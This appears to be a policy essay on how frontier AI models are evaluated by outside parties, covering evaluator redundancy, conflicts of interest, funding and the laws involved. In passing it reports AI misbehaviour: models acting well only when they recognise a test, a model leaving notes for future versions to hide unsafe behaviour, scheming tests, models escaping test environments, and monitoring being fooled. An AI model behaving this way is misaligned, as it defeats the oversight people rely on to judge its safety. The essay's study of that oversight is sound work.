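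Having two evaluators test for the same fault is more useful when people have to rely on a clean result. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a particular dangerous fault, and that evaluators never raise false alarms. After one clean report, the chance falls to 7 per cent. After two, it falls to 2.2 per cent if the evaluators' errors are independent, or 4.6 per cent if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. A developer deciding whether to release the model might accept a 2 per cent chance but not 7, depending on how bad the fault would be.

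Evaluators sometimes raise false alarms, and a second evaluator can help identify them. But if one evaluator reports a danger and the other doesn't, the developer may cite the more favourable report. The two evaluators should therefore agree on what each result would mean before they start, and they should publish both results.

OpenAI's November agreements don't assign any two evaluators the same claim to examine, but some of the questions are similar. METR and Apollo both look for misbehaviour that arises in training. If OpenAI let both study the same run, Apollo could use its own methods to check whether METR had missed attempts at subversion. This would cost less than a full second evaluation because much of the access would already be in place.

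Evaluations are easier to repeat when nobody needs the developer's permission. Anyone can download the weights of many models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a June 2025 evaluation of their models as having had no company involvement. The paper lists METR's September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 as a partnership. A second evaluator can also test a closed model after its public release, but the evaluator cannot see the training records or earlier versions, and any danger it finds may already have affected users.

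### Why evaluators make the same mistakes

Two evaluators may miss the same fault because they receive the same evidence. OpenAI chooses which models, tests and transcripts Transluce sees, and limits Apollo to agreed models and periods, so neither can find a fault that appears only in a model OpenAI withholds from both. Letting each evaluator draw its own random sample from the complete records would help. A full list of the records would also help, because an evaluator cannot request a record it doesn't know about.

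Shared tools can have the same effect. To test an AI agent, an evaluator needs software that connects the model to files, programs and other tools. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its Codex software for this purpose. Such guidance is useful because a bad set-up can make a model look less capable than it is, as OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) also discusses. But if the recommended set-up hides some ability, every evaluator who follows the guide may miss it. One evaluator could use the guide while another builds its own set-up.

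Evaluators also increasingly use AI models to read transcripts, as the Hugging Face investigators did. If two evaluators use the same model, they may overlook the same suspicious passages. The problem is worse if that model is closely related to the one they are evaluating, since it may have learned the same habits in training. Using models from different developers and having people read a random sample of transcripts would reduce the overlap in what evaluators miss.

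A small group of funders pays for most outside evaluation, which could influence what evaluators study. Sharing a funder is less likely than sharing evidence to make two evaluators miss the same flaw in a particular test. Funding matters more if nobody pays to have a subject studied, because every evaluator then misses that subject.

The model itself may also cause correlated errors. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could pass ten behavioural evaluations, and the last nine would add almost nothing to the first. Goodfire might detect this because it examines the model's internal computation as well as its behaviour, although nobody has shown that its methods can do so reliably. Two evaluators that use different methods are therefore more useful than two that run similar tests.

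### Cases where evaluators examined the same model

Evaluators usually test different things, so few published cases allow a clean comparison between them. METR and Apollo both evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer of 2026. METR estimated task length, and its estimate depended heavily on how it chose to treat the model's answers. Apollo tested for deception, scheming and sabotage, and did not find evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in its comparison models.

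METR's uncertainty and Apollo's fairly reassuring result are compatible, because METR measured what the model could do and Apollo measured what it tended to do. Apollo's conclusion also only compared the model with earlier ones, and a model can be no riskier than its predecessors and still be risky. Either report alone gives an incomplete picture, which is a good argument for dividing evaluation work by subject.

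OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions during training, advising them to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, UA.News reports. Apollo's published summary covers tests of finished and pre-release versions, which would not necessarily reveal what happened earlier in training. Apollo's access to training records in the new pilot could therefore matter more than adding another evaluator who tests only the finished model.

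The UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI's outside testers reached different positions on GPT-5.5's safeguards. According to Transformer, the institute could not properly test the fix for the jailbreak it had found, while OpenAI said its testers had confirmed that the final version blocked all "verified" high-severity jailbreaks for cyberattacks. Blocking known jailbreaks is easier than resisting a skilled team looking for new ones, so the difference may come from the version tested and the kind of test rather than from an error. Only a second attempt by the institute could have settled this.

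In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models with tests they had developed for their own, so each model was evaluated by both its developer and a rival. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models, which covered flattery of users, self-preservation, misuse and attempts to undermine oversight. Anthropic found o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models overall, but saw worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse.

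OpenAI tested how well Claude followed instructions of different priority and resisted jailbreaks, and whether it made things up or schemed. Claude did well on the instruction tests and less well on jailbreaks. On scheming it did especially well or especially badly depending on which tests OpenAI counted, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Two evaluators who each used a different part of the scheming tests could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about Claude without either making a mistake.

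Both companies had switched off some safeguards outside the models, so the results are better evidence about the models than about the products people used. Each company also had a conflict of interest, because it gains if its rival looks unsafe. Neither seems to have exploited this much, but they had agreed to publish together, and each knew the other was testing its models.

These cases suggest that a disagreement between evaluators is informative only when they publish enough detail to explain it, including at least the model version, the safeguards in place, the set-up and the scoring rules. OpenAI's right to redact evidence could remove some of these details. A second evaluator with its own access to the evidence could still check the first one's conclusion, even if the public could not.

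### What each extra evaluator costs in security

Every additional evaluator gives more people access to trade secrets and possibly dangerous models. CNA reports that developers worry embedded evaluators could take information to rivals. In the summer pilot, OpenAI had someone accompany the METR and Redwood researchers on site, and the researchers used only OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. The November programme also includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

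Each additional evaluator improves detection by less than the one before, while risks such as leaks rise more steadily. With the same 30 per cent miss rate and independent errors, the second evaluator adds 21 percentage points to the chance of finding a fault, the third 6.3 and the fourth 1.9. If each evaluator also had a 1 per cent chance of causing a serious leak, a figure used only for illustration, the chance of at least one such leak would be 3.9 per cent with four evaluators and 9.6 per cent with ten.

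If there is a 20 per cent chance that the fault exists, a second evaluator lowers the chance of missing it by 4.2 percentage points but adds about 1 point of leak risk. Adding the second evaluator is worthwhile unless a leak would do more than about four times as much harm as the missed fault, or about twice as much if the evaluators' errors have a correlation of 0.5. A fourth evaluator lowers the chance by less than 0.4 points even when errors are independent, so adding one is worthwhile only if the missed fault would do at least about 2.6 times as much harm as a leak. The case for adding an evaluator who covers a new subject is much stronger than the case for adding a fourth on an old one.

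Testing can also cause security incidents other than leaks. In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that models under test had reached real systems outside the test environment. ITPro reported that misconfigurations at one testing firm, Irregular, had led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The three developers' testing programmes looked separate but shared a supplier, so a weakness at that supplier could affect all of them. This is a common-cause failure like those in compute, except that the harm came from the supplier's work rather than from an interruption to it.

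Fortune (2026) instead concluded from the disclosures that developers still evaluate their own safety, decide which failures matter and choose what to tell the public. Both conclusions are reasonable, because the incidents strengthen the case for outside scrutiny and also show that an outside evaluator with a badly isolated test environment can create the danger it is meant to detect.

Each additional evaluator that builds its own environment would add another place where something could go wrong. Embedded evaluators can avoid this by working in the developer's environment, but they then depend on the developer's security and tools, which makes their errors more alike. One compromise is to run the most dangerous tests in a single, well-protected environment and let a second evaluator analyse the records independently. The second evaluator would catch errors of interpretation, but not faults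 in how the first ran the test.

The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, has drawn up a matrix that matches types of access to the risks they bring. This is more useful than asking whether an evaluator is "inside" or "outside". An evaluator who can question a model but not copy it poses little risk of theft. Apollo, for example, can question unfinished versions of models without needing copies of them. An evaluator who can read training code could reveal valuable methods, and one who can copy a model's weights could give away the model itself. Reading OpenAI's Slack would expose more commercial plans than technical secrets, so OpenAI could filter or supervise that access instead of refusing it.

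*Position* (2025) argues that outside evaluation of proprietary models requires privacy for both the developer and the evaluator, and explores cryptography and secure hardware as ways to provide it. If a developer can see an evaluator's test questions, it could train its next model to pass them. An evaluator who works only on the developer's devices has little protection against this. A second evaluator whose tests the developer has never seen could therefore add more than the correlation between two ordinary evaluators would suggest, even if it had less access than the first.

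## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

A developer that can choose among evaluators may choose a lenient one. Using more evaluators protects the public if they all publish their results, but it makes a misleading clean report more likely if the developer chooses which results to publish. Suppose a model has a dangerous fault and each evaluator has an independent 30 per cent chance of missing it. With one evaluator, the chance of a clean report is 30 per cent. If three evaluators test the model and all publish their results, the chance that all three miss the fault is 2.7 per cent. If the developer commissions the three tests privately and needs only one clean report to publish, its chance of getting one is 66 per cent.

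There is no public evidence that developers routinely shop for reports in this way, but their confidential contracts would make the practice hard to detect. Brundage and colleagues report that outsiders sometimes don't learn who the evaluator was.

### Why an evaluator might be lenient

An evaluator that finds a serious fault has to consider what reporting it will cost. Let F be the future profit it expects from the developer, and r the extra chance of losing that business if it reports the fault. Let q be the chance that somebody later discovers a fault it hid, and L the damage that discovery would do to the rest of its business. Hiding the fault pays if:

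r × F > q × L

If F is $1 million and r is 50 per cent, reporting the fault costs the evaluator $500,000 on average. If q is 10 per cent and L is $3 million, hiding it costs only $300,000 on average. Few evaluators would make this calculation deliberately, and Brundage and colleagues note that bias towards a client can be unconscious. It might lead an evaluator to narrow the scope slightly or to read a borderline result charitably.

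Competition for contracts raises r, because a developer with five other evaluators to choose from can easily replace a strict one. A sole evaluator is harder to replace, so r is lower, but q is also low because nobody else's work is likely to expose its mistakes. It may also favour its own methods or protect its reputation without anyone noticing.

The limits of current evaluation methods also keep q low. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative about anything beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems grow more complex. An evaluator that missed a fault can therefore often attribute the miss to the method, and that explanation may well be correct.

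Company auditors have had the same conflict for much longer. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the American energy company Enron while also auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. Enron collapsed in the early 2000s. One scandal is weak evidence about ordinary audits, but the paper also cites research finding that financial dependence systematically biases auditors towards management. Credit-rating agencies have a similar conflict, because the company that issues a bond usually pays for its rating.

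Auditing standards commonly treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. In a concentrated market, every rule of this kind further reduces the small number of firms a client can choose from. Suppose four firms can do an audit. If one sells consulting to the client and another has reached the end of its permitted term, two are left. If one of those is fully booked, the client has to use the other. For some dangers from frontier AI, there may be fewer than four firms able to do the evaluation even before any rules are applied.

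### Taking the choice away from the client

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran a field experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. It introduced random assignment of auditors, central payment, fixed fees and repeat checks. Each of these four changes alters a different part of the calculation above.

Random assignment brings r close to zero, because a factory cannot replace a strict auditor with a lenient one. Central payment prevents the factory from withholding the fee when it dislikes the result. Fixed fees prevent auditors from winning work by charging less and then doing less. Repeating one evaluation in five, with a 70 per cent chance of finding a hidden fault each time, would raise q in the example from 10 to about 23 per cent. Hiding the fault would then cost the evaluator about $680,000 on average, so reporting it would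 be more profitable even if the developer still chose the evaluator. The repeat checks would add about a fifth to the cost of evaluation.

Central payment is probably the easiest of the four to apply to AI because it needs only a fund and an agreement on who contributes. Fixed fees could work if the fund defined a few standard types of evaluation.

Assigning evaluators at random would be harder, because evaluators of frontier models specialise and there might be only one or two to choose from for a given kind of danger. Someone would also need the authority to make a developer accept the evaluator it is assigned. At present, OpenAI approves even the individual staff that Transluce sends.

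A second auditor can often repeat a pollution reading with the same type of instrument, but repeating an AI evaluation is harder because the developer may change the model or its safeguards within days. To allow a repeat check, the developer would have to preserve the version that the first evaluator tested, along with the safeguards and records. Even then, two experts might reasonably disagree about what a transcript shows, so a different answer would not prove that the first evaluator was lenient.

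The most important difference is access, which outside funding cannot secure. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may avoid findings that could lose them access to future models. A research organisation may value that access more than any fee, so paying it centrally would protect only part of what it stands to lose.

### Who pays now and who else could

Evaluators currently depend on donations and payments from developers, along with some government money. The table adds other sources that Brundage and colleagues consider possible.

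| Who pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, in money | Anthropic and Accenture | the evaluator may want to be hired again |
| The developer, in free use of its models | METR | the developer can withdraw it |
| Donors | METR | a few donors may share the same view of the risks |
| A pooled fund | proposed | one body may choose evaluators for the whole industry |
| A government | UK AI Security Institute | political pressure |
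| Insurers | proposed | they bear only the losses they cover |
| Business customers | proposed | they may care more about reliability than about public dangers |

Anthropic is paying Accenture directly because of the "importance and urgency" of the work, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, but thinks that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic had already proposed this in a policy framework in June. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

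Having someone other than Anthropic pay for the evaluation would not remove Accenture's main conflict of interest. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic formed a joint business group to bring Claude to large companies, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). If Accenture's evaluators reported that Claude was unsafe, the company could lose business with its own clients.

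Anthropic expects to invest an average of at least $200 million a year in this work. Accenture is so large that losing this money would be unlikely to threaten the whole company, even if it received all of it. Faculty, the subsidiary that leads the work, could depend on the money much more. A limit on revenue from one client should therefore apply to the unit that does the evaluation as well as to its parent.

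On 18 September, the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They set three minimum conditions, according to The Straits Times: frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them, and no payment or other reward should depend on its findings.

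Accenture appears to fail the second condition. Scale AI has a problem with the first, since Meta owns 49 per cent of it. An evaluator could meet all three conditions and still have a reason to be lenient, because the conditions allow a developer to choose the evaluator, pay it a fixed fee and decide afterwards whether to hire it again.

### METR's independence

METR avoids that problem by taking no money from AI companies or their executives. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic discussed having METR take part in embedded evaluation using its own funding. METR does accept free use of models, but this is probably a weaker inducement than cash because METR cannot pay salaries with it.

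METR also has connections to people who work for Anthropic or have invested in it, so critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, doubt its independence, according to The Straits Times. The Trump administration has also been suspicious of evaluators more broadly. Many of them have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development, according to Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*.

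Ties to Anthropic could make METR too lenient toward Anthropic, while a belief that AI is moving too fast could make it too harsh on every developer. METR has publicly reported that its researcher disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitoring with modest effort, which is some evidence against leniency. A better test would be for an evaluator with different donors and staff to repeat some of METR's work at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

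Eastland reports that Sacks has also dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". To answer that objection, evaluators would have to show that their tests predict how models behave in use, regardless of who pays for the tests.

Outside funding also doesn't help an evaluator whose sources are afraid to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. According to CNBC, two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account and says it remains committed to outside assessment. Employees who believe Balesni's account may tell evaluators less, whether or not it is right.

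### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier developers pay into a common fund that would select and pay the assessors. Each company would contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital expenditure on general-purpose AI. They estimate that a leading company, with capital expenditure of $19–100 billion, would contribute about $10–50 million, in the same range as the fees large American companies pay their auditors. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, and assessors would have to rotate after a set period with one developer.

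Capital expenditure is a poor basis for the contribution, however, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so the spending on chips and buildings appears mostly in their suppliers' accounts. Anthropic reported $482 million of capital expenditure in its prospectus, and 0.05 per cent of that is $241,000. If the fund charged the same percentage on compute spending, Anthropic would owe about $20 million a year at its third-quarter pace of spending, which is much closer to what Koivula and Tlaie intended.

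The fund would make it harder for a developer to reward leniency, but one body would choose the evaluators for the whole industry. If that body favoured one type of test, all evaluators would have a reason to specialise in it. A developer might also press its views through the fund's board. The fund could reduce both risks by having several selection panels, or by reserving part of its budget for repeating earlier evaluations with different methods.

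In September, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but said that a handful of entities should not control oversight, according to The Straits Times. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI and so is hardly neutral, but the warning applies to evaluators and their funders as much as to developers, because there are few evaluators and few funders.

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could start the fund. That would be quick, but developers would have the most influence while the rules were being written. They could reduce this influence by committing to several years of contributions in advance, so that no company could stop paying after a critical report.

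### Government and insurance money

The government funds one of the largest evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute, so the institute does not need a developer's business to survive. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, who estimate that a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on third-party safety evaluation of frontier AI.

But governments have their own interests. The Pentagon buys models from several developers, and its dispute with Anthropic shows how much pressure a government can put on a company that displeases it. A government might prefer a favourable report if it wanted a model quickly, or an unfavourable one if it were in conflict with the developer. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be free of political as well as commercial influence.

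Insurers have a more direct interest in accuracy, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues call them natural employers for auditors. Koivula and Tlaie add that lower premiums could reward developers that undergo credible evaluation. But they warn that AI's potential harms may be too widespread for ordinary insurance, and that strong liability laws would be necessary.

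A policy's coverage limit also affects which evaluations an insurer would pay for. If an insurer covers at most $1 billion of damage, it has the same financial interest in preventing a $1 billion loss as a $100 billion loss. It would pay for good evaluation of common accidents but would have too little reason to pay for evaluation of rare catastrophes.

### The January 2026 auditing proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, does not recommend a single payment model, but calls for urgent research into alternatives and for progress by the end of 2026. Its rules on independence follow those for financial auditors.

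A lead auditor should own no shares in the company under audit, and other team members should disclose any they own. People who move between developers and auditors should observe a cooling-off period, and auditors should keep consulting strictly separate from auditing. Payment should never depend on the result. The paper allows some flexibility because the field is small and because former employees of a private company such as OpenAI may find it hard to sell their shares quickly. For example, a recent employee of a developer could work on a narrow technical question as a subcontractor but could not lead the audit.

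Brundage and colleagues also think an auditor should avoid depending on any single client, but they do not set a limit on the share of revenue that one client can provide. They doubt that the 10 or 15 per cent limits used elsewhere would suit such a small industry. An evaluator that worked only for the five leading developers, in equal amounts, would get 20 per cent of its revenue from each. It would need at least half its revenue from other sources to meet a 10 per cent limit, and at least a quarter to meet a 15 per cent limit.

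Limiting the share of revenue an evaluator can earn from one developer could make the market more concentrated. If an audit costs $1 million, a firm with a 10 per cent limit needs at least $10 million in revenue to accept it. Large consultancies would easily meet that threshold, but it would keep a new specialist from taking its first big contract. A regulator could phase the limit in over an evaluator's first few years, or exempt payments from a common fund.

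The paper's four assurance levels tell readers how much confidence an audit justifies. The independence rules become stricter at each level.

| Level | Length | Access | What it could still miss | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | weeks to a few months | several versions of one system, some internal documents | concealment, or practice that differs from the documents | disclosure of conflicts |
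| 2, moderate | months | extensive documents, samples of logs, staff in several departments | undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | cooling-off periods, several sources of revenue, published terms |
| 3, high | several years | all models, and authority to examine any decision | deception that compromises the monitoring itself | payment from someone other than the developer |
| 4, very high | continuous | everything, with unannounced inspections and checks of hardware | methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | several teams with no shared dependencies |

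The paper estimates, though with great uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000–600,000 at level 1 and $1 million or more at level 2. The upper levels could cost several million dollars a year. These are small sums for the largest developers. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, or $1 million about every 16 minutes. Such a developer has much more to gain from a favourable result than from a cheap audit, so who chooses the auditor matters more than the price.

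Level 1 audits were feasible when the paper came out, and the paper predicted that level 2 audits would be feasible by the middle of 2026. It recommends level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. OpenAI's pilot with Apollo Research lasts four months, as long as a level 2 audit, but OpenAI decides which employees Apollo may interview. In the paper's level 2 audit, the interviews include staff from safety, security, policy and product teams.

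The choice of what to audit can mislead readers as much as the choice of auditor. Brundage and colleagues describe an audit that correctly finds a company's main product well controlled but doesn't examine a riskier internal model. They want auditors to be able to widen the audit's scope as problems emerge. If the company refuses access without good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

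They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal. It could set standards, inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's credentials. This would raise q in the earlier calculation, because an auditor that hid a fault would risk its credentials as well as its reputation. The oversight body would need experts who could recognise a bad evaluation, and it would have to hire them from the same small pool.

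Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that could gain from its recommendations, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AVERI, where Brundage works. This is a reason to look closely at the parts that would increase demand for audits, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong. The rules that would restrict auditors' income are more persuasive because they could reduce what these organisations earn.

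### The evaluators' own standard

AEF-1 is the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation, according to Brundage and colleagues. The AI Evaluator Forum recommends it as a baseline for contracts between developers and evaluators. Eight organisations founded the forum in December 2025, among them METR, Transluce, SecureBio, AVERI and RAND.

Under AEF-1, evaluators must disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and their payment must not depend on the results. They must also be free to choose their methods, including what they measure and what counts as success. Otherwise a developer could hire an independent evaluator to repeat tests that the developer already knows its model will pass.

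A common standard could also strengthen evaluators in negotiations. If every evaluator insists on the same minimum terms, a developer cannot get weaker terms by going to a rival evaluator. This works only if most credible evaluators join. METR and Transluce are founding members of the forum, but OpenAI's other two embedded evaluators, Apollo Research and Goodfire, are not.

The members also compete with one another and with newcomers, so an outside body should check that the standard doesn't exclude competent rivals. Security or revenue requirements could exclude them unintentionally. A disclosure rule is unlikely to, because even a three-person evaluator can publish a list of its funders.

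### What laws and pledges require

The main American and European rules and proposals leave the developer considerable freedom to choose its evaluator.

| Measure | Status | Outside check | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | voluntary pledge, signed 29 September 2026 | whether the company's controls work as intended | not specified |
| FRONTIER Act | bill, introduced 23 July 2026 | compliance for large developers, and adequacy of safeguards for the largest | the largest developers hire from licensed organisations |
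| Illinois law | state law | annual audit of compliance with its safety rules | the developer |
| EU code of practice | voluntary code linked to the AI Act | independent external evaluation | the developer, if it can find a qualified assessor |

President Trump signed the White House accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Each company agreed to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to the text in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. The accord covers companies, such as SpaceXAI, that had not announced embedded programmes of their own.

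The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord contains no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will use. The evaluator only has to assess whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended, so a developer could pass with weak controls that work as designed.

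The accord requires a committee of independent directors to receive the evaluators' reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies could strengthen this arrangement by letting the same committee choose the evaluators. Independent directors still have a duty to the company, but they are less likely than its managers to have a personal stake in a launch date.

The FRONTIER Act would set stricter requirements. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 with five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It had not become law when the House debated alternatives in September.

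Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual independent audit of whether they follow it. The newsletter article *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* explains that the largest would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether the framework is adequate. This second requirement would apply to developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over 36 months, almost certainly including Anthropic.

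A developer could still choose among licensed verifiers, but a lenient verifier would risk losing its licence. The US Department of Commerce would issue the licences and set the qualifications. Fathom (2026), the non-profit that promotes this model, supports the bill because it would let verifiers compete to improve their methods and let the government revoke the licence of a verifier whose work failed in practice. Fathom also wants the government to have more power to make developers close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

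Revoking a verifier's licence after a disaster would be a weak deterrent when disasters are rare. A verifier could approve inadequate safeguards for years before anything went wrong, and might have closed by then. The department would do better to repeat a sample of evaluations every year, as in the Gujarat reform, than to wait for failures.

The newsletter's main objection is that too few verifiers may qualify. A long wait for one could keep a safe model off the market, which might have the same effect as a ban. The bill accounts for part of this problem by requiring the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to review assessors' capacity, their independence and the barriers to entering the market every year. Fortune published a more optimistic view, that the bill would create a market for verification and attract engineers, auditors and eventually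 insurers. New entrants would take time to train, so there could be a shortage at first and a larger market later.

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models because he thinks third-party audits are insufficient. A single government reviewer would prevent developers from choosing a lenient evaluator, but there might be no one to check the reviewer's errors. Congress could combine the two approaches by having private verifiers do most of the evaluations and a government institute repeat some of them.

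The bill would also override some state laws. That could affect Illinois's audit requirement and California's SB 53, which covers many of the same risks. Developers would gain a single set of rules, but the effect on safety would depend on whether the federal audits were stricter than the state audits they replaced.

The EU code of practice goes further than the American accord because it is tied to binding law. A developer that signs and follows it is presumed to comply with the AI Act. Signatories must undergo independent external evaluation, including after a model reaches the market, at least if they can find qualified assessors. According to Brundage and colleagues, Meta and the Chinese developers were the most notable non-signatories in January 2026.

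The exception for a shortage of assessors is reasonable in a small market, but it gives a developer little reason to search hard. A public register of qualified assessors and their available dates would let the EU AI Office check a developer's claim that it couldn't find one.

The code also calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose a common way to classify the types and levels of access used in evaluating dangerous capabilities. Regulators could use it to set a minimum level of access for each kind of evaluation. Without a minimum, a developer could hire a fully independent evaluator and still limit its findings by providing a restricted model, little information and only a few days to work.
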